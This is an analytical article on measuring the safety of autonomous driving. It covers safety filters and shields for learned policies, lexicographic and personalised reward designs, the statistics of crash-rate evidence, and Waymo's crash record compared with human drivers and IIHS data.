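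After further training with this penalty, the filter changed 6.1% of the policy's actions, down from 13.7%. At ten actions a second, that is still about one correction per car every 1.6 seconds. Xu and colleagues also tested the policies with the filter switched off, and collisions had fallen from 0.89 to 0.04 per kilometre, which is still one every 25 km. If the radio link failed, these cars would be far less safe than human drivers.

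Some overrides may be unavoidable. Nageshrao and colleagues kept retraining their policy on the situations that triggered the check, and the number of triggers fell but never reached zero. They suggest that the remaining triggers were due to both the network's approximations and the check's rigid rules.

The override rate is therefore worth reporting alongside the collision rate. A high override rate can mean either that the policy is unsafe or that the shield is too strict. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) separates the two by running the same cases with and without a filter. Without the filter, a learned controller crashed in 4 of 100 junction cases with three vehicles, 12 of 100 with four and 15 of 100 with five. The filter prevented all of these crashes, but it also intervened in some cases that would have ended safely without it.

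### When a shield stops the car

Repeated unnecessary interventions can keep a car from moving at all. Suppose a car needs 4 seconds to cross a road on which traffic travels at 10 m/s with 50 metres between vehicles. If the other drivers keep their speed, each covers 40 metres in that time, so the car can cross. But if the shield allows for acceleration of 3 m/s², the distance rises to 64 metres, which is more than the gap. The shield will then keep the car waiting for as long as the traffic continues, although human drivers would cross without difficulty.

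The shape a shield uses to represent the car can have the same effect. The smallest circle around a car 4.6 metres long and 2 metres wide is 5 metres across, which doesn't fit inside a 3.5-metre lane. A shield that used this circle to keep the car between lane boundaries would never let it drive. Xu and colleagues used exact rectangles for this reason. When they replaced the rectangles with close-fitting capsules, throughput stayed the same, but cars had to switch to full braking about twice as often.

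Making the barrier in Xu and colleagues' filter stricter, by lowering α from 0.5 to 0.1, reduced the number of cars reaching their exits from 1.20 to 1.02 per second. There were no collisions at either setting, so the stricter barrier did not improve the collision rate in that test.

Better predictions can make a shield less restrictive without making it less safe. In the crossing example, a radio message confirming that the next driver will not accelerate would reduce the gap the shield requires from 64 metres to 40. This is also how the filtered policies could enter the roundabout so early. The advantage disappears in mixed traffic, because human drivers don't broadcast their intentions.

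### Ranking the aims

Another alternative to a weighted sum is to rank the aims. Li and Czarnecki (2018), in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compare this to a person who ensures safety before considering traffic rules and comfort. Their method trains a separate value estimate for each aim. At each step, it keeps the actions that are good enough for the first aim, then narrows that list using the second aim, and so on.

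Suppose the safety reward is −1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, so that the safety value of an action is roughly minus the chance of a crash. The tolerance is 0.005, and the estimates are:

| Action | Safety value | Comfort value |
|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | −0.020 | −0.1 |
| Brake gently | −0.004 | −0.3 |
| Brake hard | −0.003 | −2.0 |

Holding speed is the most comfortable action, but its safety value is 0.017 below the best. That gap exceeds the tolerance, so the method drops the action regardless of its comfort value. The other two actions are within the tolerance, and the method chooses gentle braking because it is the more comfortable of the two.

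Two actions almost never have exactly equal risk, so without the tolerance the controller would always choose the safest action and the lower aims would have no influence. But small concessions can accumulate. Li and Czarnecki guarantee that the total loss on the first aim is less than the tolerance divided by (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.99, a tolerance of 0.005 per decision could add up to 0.5 to the discounted chance of a crash. Keeping the total below 0.001 would require a tolerance of 0.00001, which is probably much smaller than the network's errors.

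An earlier version of the method used fixed thresholds, so any action with a crash risk below a set level was good enough. Li and Czarnecki warn that the resulting policies can be arbitrarily bad, because actions can meet the threshold at every step and still lead to a poor overall outcome.

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) prove in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that a family of lexicographic methods converges to policies that respect the ranking of aims. The proof doesn't guarantee that the best available policy is safe enough, because it covers only the order of the aims. A ranking can also include fixed rules. In Li and Czarnecki's design, a rule-based system can supply the list of acceptable actions for any aim, so a shield could rank first and a learned policy could handle the remaining aims.

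### Letting passengers choose the driving style

With multi-objective training, the weights on different goals can stay adjustable after training, as with Gigaflow. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025) trained a network in CARLA that lets a passenger change the weights for speed, comfort, efficiency and aggressiveness during a drive. A separate core reward, which the passenger can't change, covers collisions, lane keeping and progress.

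The weights changed how the car drove. On a right turn at a junction, the car reached about 4.1 m/s with all the weight on speed and averaged about 2 m/s with all of it on comfort. Its highest sideways acceleration was 4.2 m/s² in the aggressive setting and 0.9 m/s² in the comfort setting.

Surmann and colleagues conclude that the car adapts without getting worse at avoiding collisions. Their published collision rates can't confirm this, because each is an average over 540 combinations of weights. The average would be the same if the speed setting doubled the collision rate and the comfort setting lowered it by an equal amount.

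The averages are also poor. The car completed 57% of the route, with a driving score of 42%. It had 0.0040 collisions with vehicles and 0.0038 with other objects per unit of time. If that unit is a second, the total is about one collision every two minutes. A controller this weak may crash mostly because it lacks skill, which could hide any effect of the weights.

The reward gives no reason to expect equal collision rates. Keeping the core reward fixed doesn't make it a constraint, since training still adds it to the style rewards. Driving at the target speed with full weight on speed earns 1.75 style points every tenth of a second. Hitting an object subtracts 8.5 points plus an amount that depends on the impact, and ending the drive subtracts another 5. Less than a second of driving at that speed offsets the fixed penalties. Losing all later rewards when a crash ends the drive is a stronger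 deterrent, but the value of those rewards changes with the passenger's weights.

Other studies give mixed evidence. In Distelzweig and colleagues' tests, the aggressive setting caused the most collisions. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* switches between two separately trained networks, and neither its fast mode nor its comfort mode crashed in 25 simulated drives. The comfort mode drove only 2.5% slower than the fast mode and kept an average headway of 6.4 seconds, compared with 3.0 for the fast mode.

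Twenty-five drives without a crash are compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 11%, so the two modes could differ greatly in safety. If one mode crashed in 1% of drives and the other in 2%, researchers would need about 2,300 drives in each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

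## What do simulator scores and road records show about real safety?

A simulator score and a road record must be in the same units to be compared. Rothenhäusler and colleagues tested a policy without comfort limits. Its collision share of 0.48% converts to at least 1.9 collisions per hour of driving.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports that human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles on roads other than motorways. The study is by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that American insurers fund. At an average of 10 m/s, the human rate is one crash per 11,000 hours, and the simulated cars collided about 21,000 times as often.

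That ratio is a poor forecast of how the policy would do on a real road, partly because a simulator counts any contact between two cars, while human drivers often don't report a scraped bumper. Until 2025, American robotaxi companies also had to report almost any contact, and Teoh and colleagues judged that a reasonable person would have told the police about only 22% of those crashes. If the same share applied to the simulated collisions, the ratio would still be about 4,600.

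The scenes matter more, because they come from a dataset of moments that Waymo picked for having a lot of interaction between road users. An hour of these moments contains far more chances to collide than an hour of ordinary driving.

The conversion can also make a policy look too safe. Every car in the test ran the same policy, and Gigaflow's collision rate was much higher when it drove among CARLA's traffic instead of copies of itself. The simulated physics was also lenient. With limits on acceleration and jerk, the collision share was 1.65%, which converts to at least 6.5 collisions per hour. The simulated cars also received exact positions, so detection errors never caused a collision. A simulator rate is useful for comparing two policies in the same test, but nobody knows the factor that would convert it to a road rate.

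### How much driving does proof require?

Suppose crashes happen independently, at a constant rate of λ per kilometre. The chance of driving n kilometres without one is e^(−λn), which falls to 5% when λn is about 3. After n kilometres without a crash, the 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore

3 / n

A perfect score on Val14 is weak evidence of safety because its scenes add up to only 4.7 hours of driving. Under this bound, a planner that finishes all of them without a collision could still crash as often as once every 1.6 hours in similar scenes.

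Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report. American drivers had 77 reported injuries and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its injury rate is no higher than theirs, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 3.9 million miles without injuring anyone. To show the same for deaths, it would have to drive 275 million miles without killing anyone. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about two months to cover 3.9 million miles and 12.5 years to cover 275 million.

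Those distances assume that no deaths occur. The table shows how far a fleet would have to drive if some did, calculated with the exact Poisson distribution for rare events.

| Deaths during the test | Distance needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million miles |
| 1 | 435 million miles |
| 2 | 580 million miles |
| 5 | 960 million miles |
| 10 | 1.6 billion miles |

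Measuring the death rate precisely takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths along the way, before researchers could estimate its death rate to within 20%.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND's model, along with models from Mobileye and Volvo, for using a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. Kalra and Paddock used the binomial distribution for a record with no failures, so the criticism doesn't affect their figure of 275 million miles. It makes little difference to their figure of 8.8 billion miles, because the normal distribution works well for 96 events.

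Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not prove a car safe before it went on sale. A decade later, Waymo has driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km) without a human driver, almost the distance they calculated was needed to assess the risk of deaths. But it drove most of those miles while running a public taxi service, so the public was sharing the risk before this evidence was available.

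Waymo still doesn't publish a separate death rate, because it considers the distance driven too short for a statistically significant result. For example, Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers in the same cities were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. A fleet with the same rate would have averaged 1.1 fatal crashes over Waymo's 50 million miles, with a one-in-three chance of having none.

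Simulation can partly fill this gap. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one driver in each with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the driver who had to respond. These results are encouraging for crashes that humans cause, but they can't reveal new kinds of crashes that only an automated car would cause.

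### Waymo's own record

Waymo compares its crashes with human drivers' crashes in the five areas where it has driven most. The table covers all its driverless distance up to June 2026. The crash counts are calculated from the crash reductions Waymo publishes, and the intervals don't include uncertainty in the human crash rate.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
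|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |

The human figures come from police reports and exclude motorways. Waymo adjusts them to reflect where its cars drive most in each city, since busy central streets have more crashes per mile than quiet suburbs. It also adjusts the injury row to account for the estimated 32% of human injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.

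Chance can't plausibly explain differences this large. The remaining doubts are about how the crashes were compared. For example, Waymo leaves a crash out of the first row when it can't obtain a police report, and one or two missing crashes would matter in a count of three. Empty cars also lower the injury figures. Teoh and colleagues found nobody on board in 31 of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes they studied. Airbags work whether or not anyone is in the car, so the airbag figures don't have this problem, and they show a similar reduction.

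Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies by type of crash. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles, found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions, with an interval of 87% to 99%. The reduction is much smaller for rear-end crashes. By June 2026, Waymo had 88 rear-end crashes with an injury, against 169 expected for human drivers. These make up almost half of its injury crashes.

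Waymo's cars don't seem to be hit from behind more often than other cars, despite the worry that cautious driving leads to such crashes. In the two-vehicle crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied, other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 13 times. That rate was 40% lower than for human drivers, with an interval from 65% lower to 3% higher. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead twice, a rate 91% lower than for human drivers. Hard or unexpected braking by Waymo's cars may still have contributed to some of the crashes in which they were hit from behind.

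A crash record also misses dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash. In *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta*, Turnbull (2026) mentions reports of Waymo cars driving past stopped school buses and driving into floodwater. Passing a stopped school bus usually harms nobody, just as ignoring a stop sign usually had no consequences for the Tartu policies.

### The insurance institute's study and the Austin result

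Teoh and colleagues used a different method to check Waymo's safety, starting with the crash reports that American law requires from robotaxi companies. They removed duplicates and read the descriptions of 977 incidents from July 2021 to December 2024. They excluded those that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash. For the other 736, they judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, and counted every "maybe" as a yes.

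This left 64 crashes in 49.957 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million. The human drivers had about 900,000 crashes in 222 billion miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%.

The table gives crashes per million miles in each city. The intervals in the last column follow from the number of Waymo crashes.

| City | Waymo distance (million miles) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | 95% interval for Waymo |
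|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 0.75–1.56 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 1.01–2.30 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 0.43–2.53 |
| Austin | 0.555 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 0.44–13.0 |

Austin is the only city where Waymo's crash rate was higher than the human rate. IIHS's announcement, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), puts the difference at 4%, while the study's text gives 3%, apparently from rounded rates. Both figures are based on only two Waymo crashes. One crash would have put Waymo's rate 48% below the human rate, and three would have put it 55% above. The interval runs from one-eighth of the human rate to almost four times that rate.

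By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin, 38 times as far. It reports 0.52 injury crashes per million miles there, compared with 3.25 for human drivers. This measure differs from the one in the IIHS study, but the result makes a truly higher crash rate in Austin unlikely.

Waymo's reported safety advantage in San Francisco depends heavily on the choice of comparison group. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there than a human benchmark of 6.71 per million miles. The human injury-crash rate in the IIHS study is 1.27, and allowing for unreported crashes would raise it to about 1.9. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from geography, because the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's benchmark gives more weight to the dense streets its cars use.

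Waymo's figure is probably closer to a like-for-like comparison, but there is a benefit even without its adjustments. Waymo's own injury rate in San Francisco is 0.67 per million miles, 47% below the unadjusted IIHS figure. That comparison puts Waymo at a disadvantage, because its count includes minor injuries that human drivers might never report.

The two analyses aren't fully independent, because both rely on the distances that Waymo publishes and on crash descriptions that the companies write. IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any other operator because no other company voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. Cruise, which stopped driverless operation in 2023, had 41 reportable driverless crashes in the sample, but nobody outside the company can tell whether that was a high or low rate for the distance driven.

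Teoh and colleagues also point out that beating human drivers on average doesn't make a car safe, since the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Comparing a robotaxi with a sober, attentive driver is harder, because nobody records how far such drivers travel.

### Why the record can't credit a reward function

These figures reflect everything that keeps a Waymo car out of a crash, including its sensors and maps, the learned driving software, the layer that checks each trajectory, the choice of streets and weather in which the service runs, and the remote staff who advise the car when it meets something unusual. Reinforcement learning is one part of how Waymo trains the software, and the crash record can't show how much it contributes, let alone the effect of a particular penalty for crashing or braking. Waymo also pools data from all its software versions since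 2020, so the record doesn't describe any single policy.

To measure how a reward function affects safety, a company would have to run two fleets that differ only in the reward used for training. If a new reward halved Waymo's current rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, each fleet would have to drive about 70 million miles for the company to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the new reward cut the rate by only 10%, each fleet would need about 2.2 billion miles, eight times the total distance Waymo has driven without a human driver.

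Designers therefore have to choose between most reward functions in simulation, or by using events that are much more common than injuries.

### Disengagements

A disengagement occurs when a safety driver or remote operator takes over from the software. In *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests*, Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues (2026) recorded 30 disengagements while testing a Volkswagen van on a 9.9 km route of city streets, rural roads and motorway. The van ran Autoware, an open-source driving system with conventional planning software, so the test provides no direct evidence about reinforcement learning. The van covered 236 km in 6.3 hours over 26 rides, averaging one disengagement every 7.9 km. The researchers excluded two further rides because they knew the van's object detection wasn't working.

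They then went through the recordings to find out what had caused each one.

| What happened | Disengagements |
|---|---|
| The system lost track of an object it had already detected | 8 |
| The safety driver took over needlessly | 6 |
| The van got stuck behind vehicles parked in its lane | 6 |
| The system misread a traffic light | 4 |
| The link between software and vehicle failed | 3 |
| Another vehicle had hidden an approaching one | 2 |
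| The van's estimate of its own position drifted by about 2 metres | 1 |

Sixteen of the 30 came from faulty detection, positioning or hardware. A simulator that gives the controller exact positions and carries out every command would have produced none of them. In one case, the system lost track of a bus directly ahead and the van began to accelerate towards it. In two others, the link failed while the van was steering, and the van nearly hit the edge of the road.

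A high success rate at individual traffic lights can still mean frequent failures over whole trips. The van passed 312 of 316 lights without a disengagement, a success rate of 98.7%. A full trip has 13 lights, so at that rate about one trip in seven would include a disengagement at a light.

Seegert and colleagues compare their disengagement rate with an earlier simulation-based estimate of 0.003 crashes per mile, or one every 540 km, for an Autoware vehicle. Their rate is much higher, which they see as evidence of a gap between simulation and road. The comparison isn't fair, because most disengagements don't prevent a crash. If we exclude needless interventions, those involving traffic lights and those when the van was stuck, 13 disengagements remain that might have involved physical danger. If only two of those had ended in a crash, the crash rate would have been one per 118 km, more than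 four times the estimate. Nobody can know how many would have, because the driver took over each time.

The disengagement rate also depends on the safety driver. Without the six needless interventions, the van would have averaged one every 9.8 km with the same software. Five of the six happened as the van approached an object it had detected, probably because the driver didn't trust it to stop. A more trusting driver would have produced a better score, even if too much trust made a collision more likely. A falling disengagement rate can therefore mean that the software has improved or that safety drivers have become less quick to intervene.

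Companies' figures are even harder to compare. Seegert and colleagues cite a study of the reports California requires, in which rates ranged from 0.0002 to 3 disengagements per mile. Critics say the definition of a disengagement is vague and the reporting is inconsistent.

Sorting the interventions afterwards helps, but it requires judgement. In the Autoware test, an expert reviewed each recording. *DRARL* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) automated the sorting so that a policy trained by reinforcement learning could learn from its disengagements. The method checks whether a nearby road user did something that was rare in the policy's training. If not, it treats the intervention as casual and discards it. This keeps a nervous driver's interventions from making the policy too cautious, but it could also discard real failures in familiar situations, such as getting stuck behind a parked van.

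A disengagement count also mixes safety with progress, because it gives a blocked lane the same weight as a near collision. Eight of the 30 disengagements happened because the van had stopped safely and couldn't continue. If the engineers made the van drive around stationary vehicles sooner, the count would fall, but the van might sometimes pull out around a queue at a traffic light.

### The missing figures for comfort, delay and energy

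Waymo's public safety data include the miles driven in each area, a list of crashes, and comparison figures for human drivers. They contain nothing on how hard the cars brake, how long trips take compared with a human driver's, or how much electricity the cars use. No operator appears to publish such figures alongside its crash data.

Some operating data are available from the quarterly reports that California requires on robotaxi passenger services. One of the driverless filings for spring 2026 has more than 112,000 rows. Platform Aeronaut, a website that tracks these reports, warns that they may omit trip details or whole tables while regulators review companies' confidentiality claims. Seegert and colleagues were more open about the small Autoware test, publishing charts of the van's speed and its acceleration in both directions for every ride, next to the disengagements.

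Without these figures, outsiders can't tell what passengers and other road users give up for the lower crash rate. Waymo's cars avoided 841 injury crashes in 271.3 million miles, or one every 519,000 km. If they took 10 seconds longer per kilometre than human drivers, the fleet would spend about 1,440 extra hours on the road for each injury crash avoided, worth about €22,000 at €15 an hour. The published record is compatible with that delay, but also with the cars being as fast as human drivers and causing no delay.

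The same is true of comfort. Two fleets could have the same crash rate even if one slowed early and gently while the other often made emergency stops. The second fleet's passengers would have a much worse ride, and its safety would depend more on the drivers behind it reacting in time.
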